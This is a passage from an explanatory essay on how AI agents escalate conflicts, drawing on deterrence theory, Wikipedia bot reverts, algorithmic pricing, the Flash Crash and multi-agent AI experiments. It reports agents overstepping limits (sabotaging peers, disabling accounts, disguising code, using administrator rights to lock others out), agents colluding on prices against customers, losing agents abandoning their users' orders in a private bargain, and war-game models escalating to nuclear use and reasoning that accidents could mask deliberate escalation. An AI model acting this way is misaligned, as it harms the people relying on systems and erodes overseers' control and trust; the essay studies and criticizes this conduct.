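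Conciliation is safer in a spiral, while threats are safer against a side that treats concessions as weakness. Jervis later used the First World War as his example of the spiral and the Second as one of failed deterrence, according to notes on his *War and Misperception* at adambrown.info. According to the same notes, researchers prefer to study wars, so they know little about how accurately states see each other in peacetime. The two world wars therefore can't show how often a misperception leads to war.

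Much of the evidence a side sees during a conflict fits both models, the frightened opponent and the greedy one. Suppose the lab agent cuts the shop's memory as a penalty, and the shop agent responds by taking more than before. It might do this because it is frightened and wants to protect its website, or because it is greedy and the penalty was too small to matter. If each kind of agent would respond this way 80% of the time, a lab agent that thought the two equally likely beforehand should still think so afterwards.

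States tend to favour the second reading. The MIT note offers a psychological explanation: states underestimate how aggressive their own actions are, believe that circumstances forced them to act, and assume that the other side knows this. They then see the hostility they provoked as malice. Software agents may make a similar mistake for a simpler reason. The lab agent can read its own instructions but usually not the shop agent's, so it can tell why it edited the file but has to guess why the shop agent did.

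The lab agent would learn more from a week without making threats than from imposing another penalty. Suppose a frightened shop agent would make a new demand in such a week 10% of the time, and a greedy one 70% of the time. If a demand comes, the chance that the shop agent is greedy rises from 50% to 87.5%. If none comes, the chance that it is frightened rises from 50% to 75%. The week would still reveal more than a penalty, although a greedy agent may use the time to prepare, and a patient one may wait before making its demand.

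The MIT note also lists conditions that affect which model applies. Concessions are riskier when the other side has larger aims than it admits, when its demand is illegitimate, when it is strong enough to think it frightened its opponent into conceding, and when the concession would help it win the next dispute. For example, sole control of the settings file would help the shop agent win another dispute with the laboratory, but eight more gigabytes wouldn't.

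Some aggressors don't know that they are aggressors, and some states sincerely think their illegitimate claims are fair. The note suggests that conciliation may be safer with these states. The same may well be true of a software agent that is only following its owner's instructions, however unreasonable its demand looks to everyone else.

An agent can also be wrong about what the other side wants to avoid. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* illustrates this with Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale character who begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch, where he is at home. Theodore Roosevelt's threat to intervene in Cuba similarly invited the trouble it was meant to stop. If the shop wants an excuse to cancel its contract, a threat to make the server unusable offers it one.

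### Did Wikipedia's bots really fight?

Wikipedia's volunteers run thousands of bots, programs that correct links, formatting and other small details. Bots sometimes undo each other's work. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted reverts, edits that restore an earlier version of a page, in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. Over those ten years, each bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with 3 times for humans reverting other humans. Some of the exchanges between bots went on for years.

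Bots make far more edits than people do, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts, so the comparison needs some care. But Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even bots built with good intentions could continually undo each other's edits, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) disagreed in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, after examining what bots were doing in a larger set of 561,936 reverts of one bot by another, in articles in seven languages. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back on that page. Half the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit.

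Most of these reverts between Wikipedia bots were routine maintenance. In February 2009, for example, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. A bot called Xqbot then updated a page that redirected readers to the old title so that it sent them to the new one. Months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the same page back. This counts as a revert, but both bots were running the same code and doing the same job, so any disagreement was between the two editors.

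Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflicts between bots. At 0.5%, a bot that treated every revert as an attack would be wrong 199 times out of 200.

Geiger and Halfaker's figures seem the better guide to how much the bots fought, because they checked what the edits were for. But they relied heavily on the descriptions that bots attach to their edits, which can be wrong even if nobody intends to mislead. Both are also long-standing Wikipedia contributors who have worked for the foundation that runs it, so they know the site well but aren't entirely outsiders. The figures differ partly because Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia, while Geiger and Halfaker looked for replies on the same page. Both teams agree that the problem shrank after 2013, when a central database took over the links between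 languages that had caused most of the reverts.

Some of the fights were real.

| Bots | What went wrong | What happened | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | One wrote links in a long form that the other shortened | 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 | Somebody raised it on a discussion page, and the developer fixed it |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | A bug made CyberBot II delete references it was supposed to repair | 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 on one page in four days | Editors told CyberBot II's developer, who switched it off and fixed the bug |
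| RussBot and Cydebot | An administrator updated one bot's instructions but not the other's | The bots moved the same pages back and forth between two categories | RussBot's developer noticed and removed the outdated instruction |

CyberBot II was deleting references while still describing its edits as rescuing them. An agent that trusted the description would have missed the fault, and one that looked only at the damage might have suspected sabotage.

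In every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, people had already noticed the problem and settled it. Referral to people worked even when it took two years, partly because each bot could only repeat the same edit. Two agents with administrator rights can do much more damage to each other before anyone notices.

### A price that rose by itself

Small reactions can also build on each other. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for millions of dollars. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) names the sellers as bordeebook and profnath. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen, the biologist who discovered the prices, worked out the rules behind them by watching the page every day.

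Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't have the book and needed the margin to buy a copy if anybody ordered one. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they multiplied the price every day by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

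At that rate the price doubles about every three days. The price of bordeebook's copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. If both programs had kept their rules after this reset, bordeebook's price would have returned to its peak in 51 days. A maximum price in either program would have prevented the climb to $23 million.

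Two agents can escalate penalties in the same way. If each answers the other's last penalty with one that is 10% larger, the penalty grows by 21% a round and reaches 117 times its original size after 25 rounds, even though no single penalty is much harsher than the one before it.

### A limited sale that lost its limit

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered, within one afternoon. The official account of this "Flash Crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff of two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. The regulators themselves expressed no view on its conclusions.

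The May 6, 2010 flash crash started with a trading firm's attempt to sell futures worth $4.1 billion, as the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported. The firm had 75,000 E-Minis to sell, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. It used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

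Volume can rise without adding lasting buyers, so this rule is less cautious than it looks. Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon, traders whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second began passing the same contracts rapidly among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up owning only about 200 more, according to the passage quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program with the 9% rule sells 4,500 in the next minute instead of 900.

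The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to passages from the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in the last four and a half minutes of the slide.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The futures industry body FIA says this pause lets new orders arrive and meet the waiting sell orders. In slides presenting preliminary findings, the SEC (2010) dates the start of the rebound to the pause. The gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but orders remained far fewer than usual for a while.

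The exchange disputed the emphasis on a single seller. In a response quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling, and that market sentiment was already gloomy. The point about sentiment is fair, since the same sale on a calm day might have done little harm. But the 9% figure is weak evidence, because a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will stay near or below 9% whether or not it is destabilizing the market.

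An agent that plans a limited escalation can make the same mistake when it chooses the limit. Suppose the lab agent slows both programs by one minute for every edit to the settings file. If the shop agent tries to fix the slowdown by editing the file, each attempt adds another minute. A limit of one afternoon in total would hold no matter what the shop agent did.

### More agents, more ways to go wrong

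Errors come faster in larger groups because more pairs of agents are exchanging messages. If every pair exchanges one message an hour, two agents need almost six weeks to reach 1,000 exchanges. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and reach that number in about 12 minutes.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* names seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail, whatever their aims. Several closely match the mistakes above. Information asymmetries, where one agent knows something another doesn't, lead to false alarms. Destabilising dynamics include feedback loops like the one between the booksellers. Problems of commitment and trust include binding oneself to the wrong action.

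Network effects let a small change in a few agents alter the behaviour of a whole group, so a local misunderstanding can spread. Selection pressures act more slowly. If owners keep whichever agents win the most memory, they may end up with a server full of aggressive ones. The report also warns of emergent agency, in which a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has alone, and of new security threats. For example, an outsider who wanted to harm both the shop and the laboratory could forge a few edits to make their two agents escalate against each other.

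### Acting at the same moment

Even two cautious agents can escalate by mistake if they act before either can see what the other has done. Suppose the lab agent and the shop agent each decide to test the other by refusing to give way for ten minutes. If each picks one of the day's 144 ten-minute slots at random, they will choose the same one less than 1% of the time. But if both look for the quietest slot, they may both choose 3:00 a.m. Each then sees the other refuse to give way and concludes that it never will.

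Slow observation has a similar effect. Suppose two agents each make one move at a random time within the same hour, and each needs five minutes to notice the other's move. The chance that both move before either notices the other's move is 1 − (55 ÷ 60)<sup>2</sup>, or about 16%. If an agent learns that the other moved at almost the same time, it shouldn't treat that move as a response to its own.

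### Copies of one model

Agents built on the same AI model are especially likely to act together because they tend to respond alike to the same situation. Anthropic found this repeatedly in its experiments. In one, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a separate version of the code with the same name. When a group had to make something impressive, over half the agents built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

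The same habit did more damage when the agents' results depended on one another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their total score. In another experiment, they had to send jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs.

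Similarity probably explains only part of the flood of requests. Any agent has a reason to ask more often when the others do, and Anthropic doesn't report the same test with a mix of models. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model, but it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would.

Suppose there are two groups of ten agents, and each agent has a 10% chance of escalating on a given day. The agents in one group decide independently, while those in the other are identical and always make the same choice.

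| What happens that day | Ten independent agents | Ten identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody escalates | 35% | 90% |
| At least one escalates | 65% | 10% |
| Five or more escalate | 0.16% | 10% |
| All ten escalate | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

On average, one agent escalates per day in both groups. The independent agents cause frequent small incidents that their owners can learn from, while the identical agents look peaceful nine days out of ten and then all escalate at once. If the server can survive four agents in conflict but not five, the identical group is about 60 times as likely to bring it down.

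The game of Chicken between the shop and the laboratory shows the same effect with two agents. If they are copies that always make the same choice and hold one day in four, they collide on 25% of days, compared with 6.25% for independent agents. Their average score falls from 2.5 points to 1 (0.25 × (−5) + 0.75 × 3), no more than an agent gets by always giving way. If their choices have a correlation of one half, they collide on about 16% of days.

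Copies could benefit from this if they knew about it. An agent that is certain the other will do whatever it does can get only 3 points, if both give way, or −5, if both hold, so giving way is better. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma could have reasoned the same way and cooperated, but they didn't. If an agent gives way because it wrongly believes it faces a copy, the other side would get its 5 points. Copies can also avoid acting together by waiting a random time before they move, provided each draws its own random number.

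A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from a similar agent. A second independent alarm raised the chance of hostility from one third to 69%. But if the lab agent asks another copy of itself to look at the same logs, the copy will probably make the same mistake. If the copy always gives the same answer, its agreement adds no information, and the chance stays at one third. A person who can ask the shop what happened would be a much better check.

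## What do current AI agents do when their goals collide?

Anthropic has staged a dispute much like the one between the shop and the laboratory, but with three agents instead of two. It designed the test after seeing similar behaviour among agents in real use. Three copies of one Claude model each had their own computer, and a fourth computer held a program written in Python. Each copy was told to rewrite that program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The program could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could do what its user had asked. At first, none knew the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran the test 120 times with each model.

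Agents running on every model soon took the others for saboteurs and began sabotaging them in return. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised their own code as someone else's. Each retaliation led to another, and the attacks became more severe.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out of the machine.
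- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, for instance by standing down together.
- **No settlement:** the four hours ran out first.

With Mythos 5, one of the newer models, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or, in dozens of cases, never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

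Agents reached truces when they stopped blaming the conflict on hostility and realized that their orders were incompatible. In many of these runs, they left written apologies where the others would find them, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly". Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worse because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to achieve.

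### Force first, truce afterwards

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, locking the others out, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic says the Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively. It adds that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful steps faster.

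The lockout may have helped by stopping the fighting long enough for the agents to talk, which would support the case for escalation. But Anthropic doesn't say how many truces followed a lockout, or whether those runs settled sooner than runs in which nobody used force. The test also didn't include customers, who would have noticed an hour's lockout on a working system.

Truces may also be easier among copies of the same model. Every group in the test used a single model, and copies tend to act alike, so an agent that was ready to stop was probably facing two others that were nearly ready too. The 98% figure may not carry over to mixed groups, where a Mythos 5 agent that offers a truce to an Opus 4.6 agent might get locked out.

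### Should the agent have locked the others out?

One Mythos Preview agent had administrator rights on the shared machine and considered locking out the other two agents. In its written reasoning, it called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this against the prospect of an endless war in which the agents kept replacing each other's versions until the live program became unusable. Anthropic's quotation ends there, without showing what the agent did next.

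The agent was right to consider that the others might be working for real people. Its mistake was to compare a lockout only with endless war. Suppose the live program is worth 6 points in the language its owners really want, 1 point in either of the others (because somebody will have to redo the work) and −5 if the war goes on. These numbers are invented. With no evidence about which of the three orders should prevail, a lockout installs the right language one time in three, so it is worth:

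(6 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7

That is far better than −5. But the agent could instead stop its own work, suggest that the others do the same and ask a person to choose. If that takes a day and the delay loses 1 point, a successful request is worth 5. If the request fails, the agent can still lock the others out a day later, which is worth about 1.7. So asking first is better if it has more than a 30% chance of working.

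The Mythos 5 truces suggest that the real chance can be much higher than that, at least among copies of one model. The agent couldn't have known the real chance, but it could have sent a message and waited for answers.

A lockout could still have been the right step if certain facts had been in its favour:

- **People were depending on the program at that moment.** If each new version cut off patients or customers, even an hour's delay might be too long. On a test machine, a delay would do hardly any harm.
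- **The agent's order took priority.** It might have been newer than the others, or have come from the person in charge of the program. The agent knew its own order but had no evidence that it outranked the other two.
- **The others had refused to stop, and no person could be reached in time.** Until the agent has tried both, it doesn't know that the war is endless.
- **Somebody else could reverse the lockout.** An agent that removes every other administrator may also remove the only people who could correct its mistake.

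In the quoted reasoning, the agent addresses only the first of these, and it predicts that the program will become unusable rather than reporting that anyone has lost service.

The agent's task was to rewrite a program, and nothing in Anthropic's account of that task gives it authority over anyone else's access. Its administrator rights made the lockout possible but didn't authorize it. The agent's owner could hardly have approved the lockout in advance either, unless the owner knew about the other two agents, and the agents themselves didn't know about each other at first.

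Anthropic says it wants agents that can work unsupervised but have the judgement to stop and defer to a human, or settle things some other way, when matters are ambiguous. Three incompatible orders for one program are extremely ambiguous. A user can say in one sentence which language to use, but an agent can't work that out from anything on the machine. Owners who want an agent to be able to act in an emergency could grant it a narrow power beforehand, such as freezing all changes for an hour, including its own.

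### A tournament with a favourite

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a contest in which the best-performing version of the program would become the official one. The agent with the Rust version noted privately that Rust would probably win, then suggested an objective test that everybody could verify. It described the idea as "self-serving but genuinely principled", and reminded itself in a note not to look as if it was picking a measure that favoured it. The agents with the Go and TypeScript versions lost, conceded gracefully and handed over the program.

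This was much better than sabotage, because everybody could check the result and the losers kept their word. But the choice of test largely decided the winner, just as the choice between two mathematical definitions of a fair deal had when the shop and the laboratory were dividing server hours. TypeScript might have won if the test had been which version the owners' staff could most easily maintain.

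Even a fairer test would have left a problem, because the losing agents gave up their users' orders to honour a bargain those users had never seen. If a company needs TypeScript because the rest of its software uses it, the speed of the Rust version doesn't matter. The agents could have run the same contest and sent the results to their users as advice, leaving the decision to them.

The shop agent and the lab agent could make the same mistake. A race to see which program uses memory more efficiently would produce a clear winner, but the result wouldn't show which owner's work matters more this week or who is paying for what.

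### A peace that customers pay for

Agents with opposing goals don't always fight. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. In the standard theory, sellers of identical goods keep undercutting one another until hardly any profit is left.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

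The sellers all prefer this settlement to a price war, and they reached it without threats. But their customers pay higher prices, so anyone acting for those customers would want the arrangement to collapse. A high rate of truces is therefore good news only when the conflict between the agents was the main source of harm.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

The agents in Anthropic's experiment encountered a rival that got in the way of their job. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) instead put models in conflict from the start. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

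On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced an intention. Each then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions were described only in words and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game.

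GPT-5.2 won more games and used nuclear weapons more often when the game had a deadline. It lost all four games against the other models when there was no deadline, and rarely used nuclear weapons in them. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and used at least tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in every game. On the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, it called nuclear use extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two games out of six after winning all six without one.

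GPT-5.2 was behind in the mineral contest and almost out of time. The side with more territory on turn 15 would win everything, which made a desperate gamble attractive.

Twelve games is a small sample, but chance alone is a weak explanation for the result. If deadlines had made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins would all have fallen in the eight deadline games only about 3% of the time. A more serious problem is that the deadline games also had more alarming stories. In one, each side read that whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In another, defeat meant the end of the government and prison or execution for its leaders. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. Whichever was responsible, a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have considered GPT-5.2 cautious.

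The other players also took GPT-5.2's past restraint as a sign that it would stay restrained. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty warnings just before GPT-5.2 struck. An agent's past restraint helps predict its behavior only while the conditions that produced that restraint last.

### Why did nobody make a concession?

Nuclear threats and attacks seldom led the opponent to de-escalate. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another move, and the opponent de-escalated after 25% of them. The figure was 18% for actual use of nuclear weapons, although an appendix to the same paper counts 4 cases out of 28, or 14%. Opponents de-escalated about as often after explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, I will do that" (77 out of 285, or 27%) as after nuclear actions in general.

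De-escalation meant only that the opponent's next action was less aggressive, which is far short of a settlement. In the laboratory, escalating made sense only if a settlement was three times as likely as a breakdown, and nothing in these games comes close to that. The 25% de-escalation rate doesn't show by itself that threats made matters worse. It would have to be lower than the rate after milder moves.

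Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

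Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on an earlier experiment of this kind, had noticed the same imbalance. She told Politico that "it's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation" and that nobody really knew why, according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

The rules of Payne's game offer a simpler explanation. One of the eight actions was to stop all military activity and propose a ceasefire. This scored lower than doing nothing, so the side that proposed peace would lose ground, and no rule let the other side accept the proposal and end the game on equal terms. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions and may not have known exactly how the scoring worked, but the instructions also discouraged backing down. In one scenario, the models were told that their allies were watching and that backing down would trigger a wave of defections.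 On the server, by contrast, an agent can gain by offering an even split, which gives each side 3 points. Payne's game had no such outcome, so it is a poor test of whether models would look for one.

Payne also considers the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models to act like Cold War leaders. He replies that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently with the same briefing. Those differences show that the setting didn't dictate everything the models did, but it could still have made all three more aggressive.

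The outcome also depended on which models were paired. In a test of alliances, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than hinting at nuclear weapons. A game between two copies of Claude escalated to nuclear use on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. Opponents rated both models as highly believable. Payne concludes that believable threats can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it if both sides are committed to pressing on.

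### Accidents that only one side knows about

Payne's game also had accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the computer would replace it with one that was one to three steps harsher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident. The other side saw an attack and had to guess whether it was deliberate, much as the lab agent has to guess why its share of the memory has shrunk. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

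All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen an action one step below all-out war in the first case and three steps below in the second, where it had described its plan as controlled and strictly limited to military targets.

Claude never reached all-out war, though this may be due as much to luck as to restraint. It often went as far as threatening to destroy cities, two steps below all-out war, and Payne thinks it deliberately went no further. Stopping there was still risky. Suppose each threat carried a 10% chance of an accident that was equally likely to escalate the conflict by one, two or three steps. Each threat would then have a 6.7% chance of leading to all-out war. Claude stopped at that step ten times, so the total risk would be about 50%.

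A model that had an accident could have revealed this in a public statement. But in several games, Claude reasoned that an accident its opponent mistook for a deliberate move might provide cover for a real escalation. An admission would also have been hard to verify, because a model that escalated on purpose could also call it an accident.

### Does the same model behave the same way elsewhere?

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models run simulated countries for 14 days, eight countries at a time. Stanford HAI reports in a policy brief on the work that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and that some used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory model was the only one that hadn't been trained on human feedback, a method in which people score a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they prefer. Those models are now several generations old, and their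 results are mainly of historical interest.

In newer tests, the results depend heavily on the question. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 short dilemmas about AI risks, 379 of which have the structure of Chicken. Each one describes the four possible outcomes in words, and the model makes a single choice. Across 15 models, an average of 77% of the answers in the Chicken dilemmas were best for the two sides combined. Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at 92%, and the small model Qwen3 8B scored lowest, at 36%. This measure is a little generous, because in Chicken the total payoff is often the same whether one side gives way or both do. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the average was only 47%.

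Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for one move in the last round of a board game about two countries. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons. A launch would win at once, and the other side couldn't retaliate. The instructions said that the leaders expected to win, and made no mention of civilians or ethics. Five of the models launched in most runs whether they were losing, level or already winning. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of the English runs when it was losing, but never when it was level or ahead.

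GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the newer experiments.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Written dilemmas with the structure of Chicken (Cobben and colleagues) | Gave the best answer for both sides together 91% of the time |
| Nuclear crisis without a deadline (Payne) | Used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games |
| Nuclear crisis with a deadline (Payne) | Used nuclear weapons in all its games |
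| One move, with no possible retaliation (Touchent, in English) | Launched in all 90 runs |

Differences in the rules can explain a good deal of these results, which don't fit a single level of aggression. The Chicken dilemmas state how bad a collision would be. In Touchent's game a launch has no drawback under the rules, so it is closer to seizing the memory than to escalating. GPT-5.2 seems to have done roughly what each set of rules rewarded. An owner who tells an agent to win without saying what mustn't happen on the way should expect something similar.

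Small changes in wording also affected how often agents launched. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an order to write all its analysis in English, the rate rose from 40% to 93%. With the same English prompt and an order to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Touchent thinks Japanese writing about nuclear weapons conveys more of the suffering they caused. The jump from 40% to 93% is the more worrying result for anyone who tests agents before use, because it came from adding one sentence about how to write.

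*GT-HarmBench* also makes its dilemmas easier in one respect, by telling the model that there is another side, what that side wants and what happens if neither gives way. Anthropic's agents had to work all this out in the middle of a job, and at first they got it wrong. A good score on a written game of Chicken therefore doesn't show that an agent will notice when it is in one.

### Can an instruction make agents less aggressive?

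In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the 2024 experiment with one small model, Mistral 7B, to see whether simple measures would reduce escalation. Every action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
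|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | – | 8% |
| An order to write down how to balance its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Much less randomness in the model's choice of words | 3.33 | 48% |
| An order to write down ways of de-escalating before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

Making the model write out a plan for reducing the risk helped a lot, while telling it facts about escalation hardly helped. Without either change, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per run, or about six in total over ten runs with eight countries. Ordering the model to think about de-escalation reduced that total to zero.

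Any owner could add this one-sentence order to an agent's instructions. But Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they tested a single model and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A country that always gave way would get an excellent score. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models and lost every game against the others, so one-sided restraint can give the other side what it wants. The order also didn't stop escalation altogether. By the last day, the average score had risen to 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the order.

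Changing the structure of a dilemma may help as much as changing the agents' instructions. Cobben and colleagues added devices such as mediation to their dilemmas and improved the results by up to 31%, with mediation working best.

### Machines in a war of attrition

Language models may back down more readily than the nuclear games suggest when the only thing at stake is who quits first. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) reports that models tended to end a simple version of this kind of game early, even without extra training. They held out longer in a version where conditions changed over time.

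Other machines have done worse. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people play 30 rounds of an auction much like Shubik's dollar auction. Two players bid for a prize of 100 points in steps of 5, and both paid their final bids. Some people played each other, while others played one of two bidding programs, which were much simpler than language models and had been trained on records of human play.

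The typical pair stopped bidding at about 50 points. If the loser is one step behind, the two bids add up to 95, which leaves the players almost none of the prize to share. To come out well ahead, they have to keep the bidding low and take turns winning. Both players finished with a profit in 14.9% of the pairs of two people, but in only 5.1% of the pairs that included a program. However, the typical price was 9.3 points lower against a program, after adjusting for what people had been told about their opponent.

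The programs learned by imitating 206 pairs of people, and only 28 of those pairs ended with both players ahead. Ferraz and Houf think this was too few for the programs to learn how a truce works. Owners who train agents on records of past disputes could have the same problem, because most such records show people fighting.

People also bid differently depending on what they had read about their opponent, whoever they were really facing. The typical price was 6.7 points higher if they had read that the opponent was or might be human, and 8.8 points lower if they had read that it might be an AI trained to play optimally. Calling it just "an AI" had no detectable effect. The descriptions mainly changed how often people raised their own bid while already in the lead. So people may bid slightly less aggressively against an agent that presents itself as trained to play optimally, but those who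 read that description were also less likely to end up in a pair where both sides made a profit.

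## How can a standoff be broken at lower cost?

An agent should first say what it needs, which can remove the conflict. Suppose the lab agent writes that its analysis needs 40 gigabytes for twelve hours a day, at any time of day. The shop agent answers that the website needs 40 gigabytes only between 9 a.m. and 7 p.m. The lab can have its 40 gigabytes overnight, and neither owner loses anything. The agents could have swapped numbers in a file for weeks without finding this out.

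Agents don't reliably volunteer such facts. In one of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two people to hire. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong choice, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models 17 to 36% of the time. Owners should therefore tell their agents to state their orders when they run into a conflict.

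Disclosure fails if the other side lies or exploits what it learns. Anthropic also had agents choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Even honest disclosure can be unwise. If the laboratory reveals that its analysis is due on Friday, a greedy shop agent knows it only has to hold out until Thursday. The lab agent can explain what it needs without saying how long it can wait.

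### A small concession

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for the United States and the Soviet Union to back out of their arms race. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, makes it on schedule without waiting for a deal, and invites the other to respond in kind. The first side keeps enough strength to defend itself. If the other side responds well, the first side makes a larger concession next.

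Suppose both agents on the server are holding, and each loses 5 points a day. The lab agent announces that it will give way on Tuesday and asks the shop agent to give way on Wednesday. If the shop agent does, they can keep taking turns and average 3 points a day each, the same as with an even split. If it doesn't, the lab agent has still earned 1 point on Tuesday instead of losing 5.

The shop agent may take the concession as a sign of weakness and hold out longer. Each extra day of collision leaves the laboratory 8 points worse off than an even split would. The concession gains the laboratory 6 points on Tuesday, so it is worth making if it prolongs the standoff by less than three quarters of a day on average.

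Laboratory evidence suggests that a conciliatory side should be ready to defend itself. In one experiment, a scripted opponent answered people's penalties with retaliation of varying severity, then began making honest promises to cooperate. People cooperated more at first if the retaliation had matched their penalty than if it had been harsher or milder. The effect faded, presumably because the opponent never retaliated when people exploited its promises. But an opponent that hadn't retaliated against the earlier penalties at all did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally, so the case for matching penalties is weak.

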